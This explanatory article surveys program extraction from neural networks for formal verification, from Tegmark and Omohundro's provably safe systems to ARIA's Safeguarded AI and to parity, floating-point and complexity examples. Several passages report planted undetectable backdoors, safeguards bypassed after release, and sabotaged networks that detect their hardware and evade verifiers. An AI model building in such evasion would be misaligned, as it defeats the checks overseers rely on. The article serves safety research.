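# Extracting verifiable programs from neural networks

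## The proposal to replace neural networks with verified code

Program extraction is the attempt to work out the procedure a neural network has learned from examples and write it as ordinary source code. People can read source code, and computer scientists have long experience of proving theorems about it, whereas the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained network are much harder to read and reason about. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed letting a network do the learning, then extracting the program, proving that it behaves acceptably, and running it in the network's place. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the fullest argument for this as a safety strategy. It draws on two fields that rarely overlap, the study of what goes on inside networks and the mathematics of proving software correct.

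### Networks and proofs

A neural network is a mathematical function made of a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to each sum (often one that turns negative values into zero), and repeats. A training algorithm sets the weights, so nobody picks them by hand. The algorithm starts from random weights. It then measures the error on a batch of examples, calculates how a small change to each weight would alter that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating these steps many thousands of times. The trained network (N) has a procedure for its task that exists only in the values of the weights.

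A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory, a list of numbers called the hidden state. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, write it as a pair of functions:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $h_i$ is the hidden state after the network has processed that input, and $y_i$ is the output. In a network that adds two binary numbers column by column, $x_i$ is the two digits in the current column, and the hidden state must hold at least the carry. The same $f$ and $g$ apply at every step, so the network can accept inputs of any length.

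A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes a whole sequence at once and keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores how relevant the other positions are, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds in a mixture of the other positions' contents in those proportions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which are plain multiply-and-add networks, then work on each position separately. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable.

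Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, using its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs). Its practitioners contrast it with behavioural evaluation, which judges a network only by its responses to test inputs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour. Turning a network into working code is a more demanding goal. According to Michaud and colleagues, earlier efforts mostly relied on researchers inspecting networks by hand, case by case, and produced pseudocode at best.

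Formal verification means proving, by reasoning that a machine can check, that a system meets a specification on every input covered. A specification (S) is a precise statement of what a program or network must do. For a sorting program, it might require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the items of the input. Testing checks only the inputs that testers try, whereas a proof also covers those they didn't think of. De Moura's *Why Lean?* (2026) presents a theorem about a version of the compression library zlib. For every compression level and all data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. The size limit defines the theorem's declared domain (D), the set of inputs over which the claim holds. The theorem offers no assurance for data of that size or larger.

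Verification relies mainly on two kinds of software, SMT solvers and proof assistants. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold, and returns an example if they can. To verify a program, an engineer gives the solver the program's logic together with the assertion that S fails. If the constraints have no solution, S holds throughout the domain. Any solution is a counterexample, an input on which S fails. A proof assistant such as Lean is a language for writing definitions, programs and proofs, with a small core program, the kernel, that checks every inference. The proof may be enormous and written by a machine, but according to de Moura, Lean's chief architect, a user need only trust the kernel, and Lean has several independent kernels.

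### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument

Tegmark and Omohundro begin with the security problem of keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human ability across the board, under human control even when the AI or its user is hostile. They consider training a model to behave more agreeably valuable but insufficient for this. Proof seems stronger to them because no system, however capable, can prove a falsehood or do something provably impossible. Conversely, they argue from Gödel's completeness theorem and the finite number of states in any real computer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. They therefore call provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI in the paper's subtitle.

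Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to run proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. They define it as software that can output, on demand, a proof that it meets certain formal specifications. Its early applications were to modest properties such as type safety (the program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Under their proposal, chips and operating systems would block all other code. They also make a prediction they call controversial, that proof-carrying code will generally not consist of neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model appear too messy to verify easily. But networks do many things that nobody knows how to program, so Tegmark and Omohundro use three premises to explain how society could stop running networks without losing those abilities.

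*Networks are valuable because they can learn.* A network's output varies smoothly with its weights, so each training step can use calculus to find how to adjust them to reduce error. A search for a Python program with low error can't use this method because programs are discrete, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro attribute the power of networks to this differentiability and see no benefit in their inscrutability: "The black box helps for learning, not for execution."

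*Once training has found an algorithm, ordinary code can run it without losing performance.* On this view, a trained network is just one massively parallel way of computing, and conventional software can use the same graphics processors with similar efficiency. Proponents expect no drop in performance if verified software replicates what a powerful network does. They suggest it might even perform better, since neural networks do worse than older methods on some basic tasks, such as interpolating between data points in few dimensions.

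*Code can carry a machine-checked proof.* This premise relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, so finding one means searching a space that grows exponentially with the length allowed. Checking one is mechanical, and the verifier for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI can therefore write both the code and the proof, as long as it does not write the checker.

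People had built verified software on a serious scale before 2023, but slowly. Tegmark and Omohundro cite the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. Formally proving its properties took what they call "gargantuan effort". They also cite Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which still needs hints from the programmer in complex cases, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. They expected AI to take over this work. Automatic provers could prove 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. Splitting a problem into parts would help further. Searching separately for two proofs of length $n$ means checking about $2^n + 2^n$ candidates, compared with $2^{2n}$ for one proof of twice the length. For $n = 20$, that is about two million candidates instead of a trillion.

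From these premises they derive a procedure with four steps:

1. Discover the required algorithms and knowledge. For many tasks machine learning already does this better than people, although it leaves the result locked in a black box.
2. Create the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep this job, with AI helping to make sure that nothing desirable is missing.
3. Generate code that meets the specification.
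4. Generate a proof that the code meets it.

They write that the hard parts are generating the code and the proof, and that it is often better to produce them together than to write a program and then look for its proof.

The proposal includes two ways of getting the code. One is to have a language model write it directly. Human scientists do something comparable, since their brains are as opaque as any network, but they can state how objects move under gravity in symbols that someone else can program. Humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can turn most of its own tacit knowledge into code. Some researchers think that will be too late for a safety method to start working.

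A different AI with full access to the trained network works out the algorithm the network has learned, so the network does not need to be able to explain itself. Tegmark and Omohundro call this artificial neuroscience and think it is easier than biological neuroscience, because researchers can observe every neuron's activity and the strength of every connection, and can train simplified networks to study general principles. They want mechanistic interpretability to progress from diagnosing a system's trustworthiness to improving it and finally to guaranteeing it. A guarantee will be possible only when tools can convert what a network has learned into verified code.

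They also proposed a way to measure progress. Researchers would use a verified program, such as the sorting algorithm Quicksort, to generate unsorted lists and their sorted versions, then train a network on these pairs. They would then test whether a tool, given the network, can automatically recover whatever sorting algorithm it has found. Michaud and colleagues, with Tegmark as senior author, later built a first system of this general kind for small recurrent networks. They describe the larger ambition as "transforming AI models into programs that can be formally verified". They say most people consider this out of reach for powerful systems because networks seem too messy to verify and converting them into code by interpretability seems to take too much labour.

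### Extraction and guaranteed safe AI

A year after the 2023 paper, both its authors joined a larger group in proposing a more general framework. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world. A safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof certificate that others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

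One of the paper's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system must be able to verify that the risk from a given sequence stays below a conservative bound. The example also shows why the authors want a world model, since without one a verifier can only establish relations between inputs and outputs, not whether an output would cause harm in the world.

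Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and includes formal proof, where that bound is zero. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. They object that testing can miss the failures that matter. A developer could plant a backdoor in a network and make it cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger, and users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand.

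None of this requires extraction. If the verifier and the world model together establish that an AI's output satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody understands how the AI works. The paper discusses extraction in two places. One is at the end of the discussion of verifiers, where the authors present it as a complementary approach. Engineers could replace networks with conventional, verifiable software, either throughout a deployed system or in its key modules. They could produce that software through AI-powered program synthesis or by distilling learned algorithms with automated interpretability tools.

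The other passage presents extraction as an alternative to the framework. Researchers would extract an interpretable policy, meaning a readable rule for choosing actions, from a black-box system and prove safety properties of the policy directly, without a separate world model. Dalrymple and colleagues think this could be easier if adequate world models, or methods of verifying systems against them, turn out to be intractable. It could also be harder, because a policy may be far more complex than the world it operates in. For example, a program that plays chess well is longer than the rules of chess, and a program that is good at proving theorems in Euclidean geometry is much harder to write down than the axioms. They leave it as an empirical question which approach is easier in a given domain.

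### The programme in 2026

Since 2023 the proposers and their allies have put much of their effort into having AI write verified code directly. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) still urged developers not to deploy their most powerful networks, but to use them to learn algorithms for formally verified software. The network itself now exports those algorithms, however. In this method, which Tegmark calls "vericoding", a person writes the specification and an AI writes the program and its proof. He conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence, which would turn the earlier worry about timing into a reason for optimism.

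Signal Shot, the current flagship project of Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation, aims to verify the code behind the messaging app Signal. Tegmark (2026) describes the process in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*. Software translates the existing Rust code into Lean, people write the specifications, coding agents can write the proofs, and Lean checks them. Because the project starts from a conventional program, it does not need to extract one from a network. Omohundro has turned more towards enforcement. He argues in *Regulating AGI* that AGI will make regulation by legal liability obsolete and that mathematically provable contracts could take over. In the 2023 paper, provable contracts meant secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it.

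The largest related programme with a public budget is Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, lead author of the 2024 framework paper, first ran the programme and is now its technical advisor; Nora Ammann now directs it. ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI* gives its funding as £59m. The programme originally included a strand to develop specialised machine-learning systems. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA dropped this strand because general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities it wanted would soon exist anyway.

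Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that £18m moved from that strand to the tooling, a mathematical toolkit that fleets of AI agents are meant to use to produce formally verified artefacts. Cybersecurity comes first among the applications, and the programme ends in 2027. ARIA is also spending £22m on eight projects to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

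ARIA's plans still include neural networks. Ammann wants the toolkit to express systems that contain them, such as a machine with a neural controller. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compares powerful AI to uranium, which is unsafe in itself but useful inside an engineered containment vessel. The contained AI would produce artefacts with proofs attached. These might include small neural networks that each do one job, so that people can check what they do. Dalrymple still considers the approach technically feasible, but he has given up its political premise that every actor with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to work this way.

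Extraction remains the less used of the two routes to verified code, and the 2023 argument leaves open whether the extracted program (P) does what the network (N) did. The theorem at the end of the four steps relates P only to the specification. This doesn't matter for sorting, because anyone can write the full specification, and a program that meets it sorts correctly whatever network it came from. Nobody has a full specification for translation, which is much of the reason for training a network to do it. A proof can then cover only the properties that someone has managed to state. For everything else, the expectation that code will replace the network without loss depends on P doing what N did.

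We therefore need to find out how far extraction has worked, including on which networks, for which tasks and with how much human help. We also need to find out whether anyone can prove that P equals N, meaning that both give the same output on every input in a declared domain. Extraction can succeed without such a proof, since a program may agree with its network on every input tried and differ on the next one. In its survey of related work, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) lists methods that recover programs from transformers separately from methods that prove guarantees about a network or a part of it, and notes that the proof methods still run only on small models.

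## What it means for a program to match a network

The claim that an extracted program matches its network can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence. Below, $N(x)$ and $P(x)$ are the outputs of the network and the program on an input $x$.

*P meets S.* For every input $x$ in the declared domain D, the specification S allows the output $P(x)$. This claim is about whether the program is correct and does not depend on the network.

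*P equals N on D* if $P(x) = N(x)$ for every $x$ in D. P and N can be equal on D and both violate the specification, because this definition does not refer to it.

A program $P$ can match a network $N$ on a sample of inputs. To measure this, we run both on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and compute the match accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which their outputs agree. Even a match accuracy of 100% doesn't establish that they agree on any other input.

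The proof that engineers need depends on which system they run. If they replace the network N with the program P, they need a proof that P meets the specification S. Differences between P and N do no harm if S captures everything users care about, and they may even be improvements. If S covers only part of the task, as with translation, trust in the rest still depends on P doing what N did.

Now suppose N stays in service and P only explains it. A proof that P meets S applies to N only if someone also proves that P equals N on D. Given both proofs, for any x in D, S allows $P(x)$ and $P(x) = N(x)$, so S allows $N(x)$. Engineers could instead prove directly that N meets S, as existing verifiers of neural networks try to do, so using P is worthwhile only if the two proofs are easier than the direct one. Equality on D also transfers only properties of the outputs. For example, a proof that P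 always finishes within a millisecond doesn't show that N does.

If P and N have been shown to agree only on a sample of inputs, rather than on all of them, the conclusion about N is statistical. If P always meets S, and P and N disagree on at most a fraction $p$ of the inputs that arise in use, then N violates S on at most a fraction $p$ of them. That may be enough for a company concerned with average quality, but it offers little protection against the hostile users and hostile AI that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, because an adversary can search for the inputs on which N violates S.

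### A network that computes parity

A very small recurrent network shows how the claims come apart. Its task is parity: given a string of zeros and ones, output 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The hidden state is a single number $h$, which starts at 0. For each digit $x$ the network replaces $h$ with

$$h' = \mathrm{relu}(h + x) - c \cdot \mathrm{relu}(h + x - 1),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. After the last digit the network outputs 1 if $h$ is over 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight $c$ is a number that training would set.

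Take $c = 2$ first. Only four cases can arise:

- From $h = 0$, reading a 0 gives $0 - 2 \cdot 0 = 0$.
- From $h = 0$, reading a 1 gives $1 - 2 \cdot 0 = 1$.
- From $h = 1$, reading a 0 gives $1 - 2 \cdot 0 = 1$.
- From $h = 1$, reading a 1 gives $2 - 2 \cdot 1 = 0$.

From state 0 or 1, the network can only reach 0 or 1. Reading a zero leaves the state unchanged, and reading a one switches it. It follows by induction that $h$ is 1 exactly when the count of ones so far is odd. This is true before the first digit, when $h = 0$ and the count is zero, which is even. If it is true after any number of digits, the four cases show that it remains true after the next one. Checking these four cases therefore proves that the network is correct on strings of every length.

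Training rarely lands exactly on an integer, so now take $c = 1.995$. The state still stays between 0 and 1, and a zero still leaves it alone. A one changes it to $h' = (h + 1) - 1.995h = 1 - 0.995h$. After $n$ ones, with any number of zeros among them, the state is

$$h_n = \frac{1 - (-0.995)^n}{1.995}.$$

The state alternates between high and low values, but each swing is 0.5% smaller than the last, and both values converge to $1/1.995 \approx 0.50125$, just above the threshold of 0.5.

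| Ones read | State, $c = 2$ | State, $c = 1.995$ | Correct output | Output, $c = 1.995$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.995025 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.197609 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,194 | 0 | 0.499992 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,195 | 1 | 0.502508 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,196 | 0 | 0.500004 | 0 | 1 |

After an odd number of ones, the state is always above 0.50125, so the output is right. After an even number $n$ of ones, the output is wrong once $0.995^n$ falls below 0.0025, which happens when $n$ exceeds 1,195.3. The first error therefore comes after 1,196 ones. From then on the network always outputs 1, so it is wrong whenever the number of ones is even.

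Tests would be very unlikely to reveal this. The network is right on all roughly two million strings of up to 20 digits. Longer random strings hardly help, because a random string of 2,000 digits has about 1,000 ones, and the chance that it has 1,196 or more is below one in $10^{16}$.

An extraction tool will probably round 1.995 to 2. MIPS, the extraction system of Michaud and colleagues, rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. By the induction above, the resulting program P meets S at every length, but it does not equal N, because the two differ on the string of 1,196 ones. The rounding repairs a fault if P replaces N, but if N stays in use with P as its documentation, anyone who relies on the proof about P will be wrong about N on long inputs. For strings of at most 1,195 digits, the formula for $h_n$ proves that P equals N, so N is correct on those strings.

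The size of the rounding does not determine whether the program matches the network either. With $c = 2.005$, which is as far from 2 as 1.995 is, the network is correct at every length. Its state always stays in a low band from −0.005 to 0.000025 or a high band from 0.995 to 1. A one moves the state to the other band and a zero keeps it in the same band, because the relu functions clip the slight undershoot below zero before it can grow. Rounding 2.005 to 2 therefore gives a program that matches its network on every string, while rounding 1.995 to 2 does not. Distinguishing the two cases requires working out how the error behaves over many steps.

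### Kinds of agreement

Reports of a match between P and N differ in which inputs they cover and in how closely the outputs have to agree.

Random sampling gives the weakest result. If P and N disagree on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. For $n$ = 65,536, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 0.0046%, so a run with no disagreements shows with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about one in 22,000. This holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use and the network wasn't chosen because it passed them. Michaud and colleagues used batches of 65,536 samples to judge whether a trained network had reached perfect accuracy on its task. But they trained five networks for each architecture and kept trying architectures until one passed. This gave networks with rare faults many chances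 to pass, so the simple bound is too optimistic for the network they selected. They also describe their aim as a program with "equivalent input-output behavior", by which they mean that if the network is fully accurate on a given dataset, the program should be too, and this requires agreement only on a sample.

When the domain is small enough, running P and N on every input can prove that they match on that domain. The MIPS benchmark consists of tasks on one or two lists of length 10 or 20. Two strings of ten bits make $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 cases, only 16 times the size of the sample, and a computer can test them all. Two strings of 20 bits make about 1.1 trillion cases, which would take nearly 13 days at a million a second, and each extra bit doubles the time. A recurrent network also accepts strings longer than ten bits, and a complete check at length ten doesn't prove that P and N match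 on those.

Proving that P matches N on inputs of every length requires an argument that does not list the inputs. The usual method is to find a relation between the states of P and N that holds at the start, is preserved by every possible step, and guarantees equal outputs. For the parity network with $c = 2.005$, the relation is that N's state is in the low band when P's state is 0 and in the high band when P's state is 1.

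How closely the outputs must agree is a separate choice, and many claims cover only the final decision. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares programs with circuits, the parts of a transformer that produce one behaviour, by which of a few candidate tokens (units of text) gets the highest score. In one task, the only candidates are a single and a double closing quotation mark. The result holds for every prompt in a declared finite domain, but it does not cover the scores of any other tokens.

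A numerical comparison instead requires $|P(x) - N(x)| \le \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in D, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error. This can expose a fault much earlier. If a tester compared the hidden states of the two parity systems with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the string 11 would already fail, since P's state is 0 and N's is 0.005. Comparing only the answers would reveal no fault until the string had 1,196 ones.

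If every score from the program P is within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding score from the network N, the two are guaranteed to pick the same winner only if N's top score leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. P and N can also pick the same winner on every input while giving very different scores. None of these kinds of agreement requires P to go through the same internal steps as N.

### Exact numbers and floating-point numbers

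The calculations above treat $h$ as an exact number, but a computer stores numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of binary digits, and rounds after nearly every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a simple example: $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes out as 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because the 32-bit format cannot hold $2^{24} + 1$. The order of operations also affects the result, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. So "N" can refer either to the function that the weights define in exact arithmetic or to what a particular machine computes, and anyone claiming that P equals N has to specify which.

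Floating-point rounding makes no difference for the parity network with $c = 2$, because every intermediate value is a small integer that floating point stores exactly. It can make a difference with $c = 1.995$, which binary can't represent exactly. After 1,196 ones, the state clears the threshold by only 0.0000044. Rounding errors of around 0.0000001 per step can add up to more than that, so a 32-bit version may first fail a few ones earlier or later than the formula predicts.

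Most neural network verifiers prove theorems about the network in exact arithmetic, without rounding. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this can matter in practice by finding inputs that contradicted a verifier's conclusions about trained networks. Rounding can break even simple properties. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to their sums, never decreases as its input grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) plots a 32-bit implementation that sometimes decreases.

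*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives the best measurement of how much the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic matters. Murray tested a formally verified certifier, which checks that no image within a set distance of a given image would receive a different label. The certifier computes in exact rational arithmetic, but the networks it certifies run in 32-bit floating point. For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. A search around the certified test images found no false certificates at the distances people use.

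Murray then altered the network that reads handwritten digits, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In floating point, rounding such large values loses the small differences that decide the label. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. The same alteration to a network for colour photographs produced 370 false certificates. The gap between exact and floating-point arithmetic was harmless except in the sabotaged networks, where it was serious. A certifier that uses exact arithmetic cannot tell these networks from ordinary ones. Szász and colleagues had already built networks in 2025 that detect the precision or order of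 operations on the machine running them and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to catch this.

One way to close the gap is to bound the rounding error. Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to prove a limit on how far rounding can move a network's outputs anywhere within the certified distance, and the certifier requires that much extra margin. Another way is to prove that two pieces of code perform the same operations, so that rounding affects both alike. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) does this for kernels (short programs for graphics processors) written by language models. In one case, the Lean proof leaves the exponential function uninterpreted, so it shows that the kernel equals its reference whatever the hardware returns for an exponential. The checker rejected a different kernel that used a faster version of the exponential,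 because the two versions differ in their final bits. Somani takes a more modest approach, proving claims about an exact rational version of each circuit and separately checking the real code by running it on the whole domain.

### What algorithms can and cannot decide

Complexity theory describes how the worst-case running time must grow for a general tool that takes any program P and network N and reports whether they are equal. For some kinds of network, it shows that no such tool can exist.

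The results for feedforward networks, which have no memory and take an input of fixed size, concern whether any permitted input leads to an output that meets given constraints. The network is built from relu functions, and the constraints on its input and output are linear. To check safety, a verifier uses "the output is unsafe" as the output constraint. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, but their proof involved guessing the input, a list of real numbers, without limiting how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired the proof by guessing which relu functions are active instead. Once those are fixed, the network is linear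 and standard methods solve the rest quickly. With $n$ relu functions, there are up to $2^n$ combinations of active functions to try. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) adds a direct proof of the missing limit on the size of the numbers.

Checking whether two relu networks are equal is similarly hard. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), finding an input on which two networks differ by at least $\varepsilon$ is NP-complete. Proving that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete (coNP is the class of problems whose counterexamples can be checked quickly). *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) points out that checking whether two networks always choose the same top answer needs its own hardness proof, because a counterexample must give another answer a strictly larger score. *The Computational Complexity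 of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that checking exact equality has a fast algorithm for networks with one hidden layer but is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that verification remains NP-complete when a network's numbers are rounded to a fixed width. They trace the extra difficulty that earlier work seemed to find with fixed-width numbers to a richer language for specifications.

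All these results describe the worst case. A solver may still handle a particular network quickly, and a computer can check a domain of a million inputs by trying every one. The results also apply to recurrent networks on inputs up to a fixed length, since one can write out each step as a new layer. For example, the parity network over 1,196 digits becomes a feedforward network with 2,392 relu functions.

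If strings can be any length, whether a program matches a network can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove this for recurrent ReLU networks that assign a weight to every string, compared with probabilistic automata, which are finite state machines with probabilities on their moves. The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program ever stops and which Alan Turing showed to be undecidable. A recurrent network with exact arithmetic can simulate any program, because a single fraction with enough digits can store the program's entire memory. Marzouk and de la Higuera build a network that assigns the string of $n$ letters the weight $1/2^{n+1}$ until the simulated program stops, and a different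 weight after that. They compare it with a one-state automaton that assigns $1/2^{n+1}$ for every $n$. The two are equal exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that decided equality would also decide the halting problem.

This rules out a tool that works for all pairs, but a proof for one pair is still possible, and the parity network with $c = 2$ has one. It is also still possible to check all strings up to a maximum length $m$. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this is EXP-hard, so the running time can grow exponentially with the number of digits in $m$. In their one-letter construction, though, there are only 1,001 strings to compare when $m$ is 1,000. They also show that when the weights are probabilities that sum to one, it is decidable whether the two models differ by more than $c$ on any string of any length. An algorithm can go through the strings in order until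 the remaining strings have a total probability of less than $c$ under each model.

The undecidability proof also depends on numbers with unlimited digits, which no real computer has. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with $D$ hidden numbers of $k$ bits each is a finite state machine with at most $2^{kD}$ states. An algorithm can decide whether two finite state machines agree on inputs of every length, in time that grows modestly with the number of states. The parity network in 32-bit arithmetic has at most 4.3 billion states, so this check is feasible. A network with ten 32-bit hidden numbers could have up to about $2 \times 10^{96}$ states, so a proof would require finding structure that makes most of them irrelevant.

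Transformers follow the same pattern. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether a transformer accepts any input. This is a special case of equality, since a transformer that accepts nothing equals the program that always rejects. They prove the question undecidable for an idealised design in which attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions, even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the input length is capped, the question is decidable for any transformer that a computer can run. It is also decidable for inputs of any length if the arithmetic has a fixed width, as on real hardware, but deciding it takes at least exponential time in the worst case.

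Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that, for transformers in which each attention head picks out exactly one position, deciding equality takes memory that grows exponentially with the transformers' size. This is because small transformers of this kind can check that a string records every step of an enormous counter. Some therefore grow only polynomially in $n$, yet the shortest string they accept has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is more than $10^{19}$ for $n = 6$. On every shorter string, such a transformer behaves exactly like a program that always rejects, a more extreme version of the parity network's error-free record up to 1,195.

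Extracting a readable program first does not automatically avoid these limits. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Programs in one of these languages, C-RASP, count how many positions so far have some property and compare the counts. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that no algorithm can decide in general whether two C-RASP programs accept the same strings, even if the programs nest counting only two levels deep. Their proof turns any polynomial equation into a program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide which equations have such solutions, so none can decide which of these programs are equivalent to the program that rejects every string. So no computable formula can take a program size and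 give a test length such that any two programs of that size that agree on all strings up to that length also agree on all longer ones.

A safe test length does exist for programs that only count up to a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues show that these programs correspond to transformers that round inside attention as well as outside it, which is closer to real hardware. If two such programs agree on all strings up to a length exponential in their size, they agree on every string. For some pairs, no shorter length is enough. A program that accepts only the string of exactly $2^{40}$ letters (about a trillion) takes little more than 40 bits to write down, and it differs from a program that rejects everything only on that string. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the number of examples needed to learn such a program perfectly is also exponential in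 the program's size.

Although the general problem is undecidable, practical tools can still succeed on the programs people care about. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing model checker to test whether C-RASP programs are equivalent. This approach cannot handle parity, however, because no C-RASP program can compute it.

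## Turning recurrent networks into state machines and Python code

A recurrent network run in floating-point arithmetic is already a finite state machine, but it has far too many states to list. The goal of extraction is to find a much smaller machine that behaves the same way. Such a machine exists when large groups of hidden states are interchangeable, as in the parity network with $c = 2.005$, where every state in the low band leads to the same outputs. Researchers have extracted such machines since the 1990s. MIPS also turns the machine into a short Python program.

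### Extraction by queries and counterexamples

Early methods divided the space of hidden states in advance. In 1996 Omlin and Giles split the space into boxes by cutting the range of each hidden number into $q$ equal intervals, and treated each box as one state. They ran the network from one sample point in each box they reached to see where each input symbol led. With 50 hidden numbers, even $q = 2$ gives $2^{50}$ boxes, about $10^{15}$. Other researchers grouped sampled hidden states with a clustering algorithm, which meant choosing the number of groups beforehand. Neither approach can correct a division that is too coarse.

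In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav instead started from a single region and divided it only when the network's behaviour required it. They built on $L^*$, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a deterministic finite automaton, a finite state machine that accepts or rejects each string. $L^*$ needs to know whether the automaton should accept particular strings (membership queries) and whether a complete proposed automaton is correct (equivalence queries). If the proposed automaton is wrong, $L^*$ needs a counterexample, which it uses to add states before proposing a new automaton.

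Running the network answers a membership query. An equivalence query is much harder, because answering it means checking whether the proposed automaton matches the network on strings of every length. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the automaton with a second, rough model of the network, in which each region of hidden states counts as one state. If the two models classify a string differently, running the network on that string shows which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, $L^*$ receives the string as a counterexample. If the region model is wrong, the method splits a region and restarts the comparison.

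Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network. But the method stops when its two models agree with each other, and Weiss and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee that either matches the network. For the parity network with $c = 1.995$, a few membership queries on strings such as 0, 1, 10 and 11 suggest the correct two-state automaton. The region model begins with one region, which contains both the starting state 0 and the state 1 reached after reading a single 1. These correspond to different states of the automaton, so the method splits the region. Reading a second 1 gives the state 0.005, which is in the same region as 0. With nothing new to explore, the method accepts the automaton, even though the network classifies the string of 1,196 ones differently.

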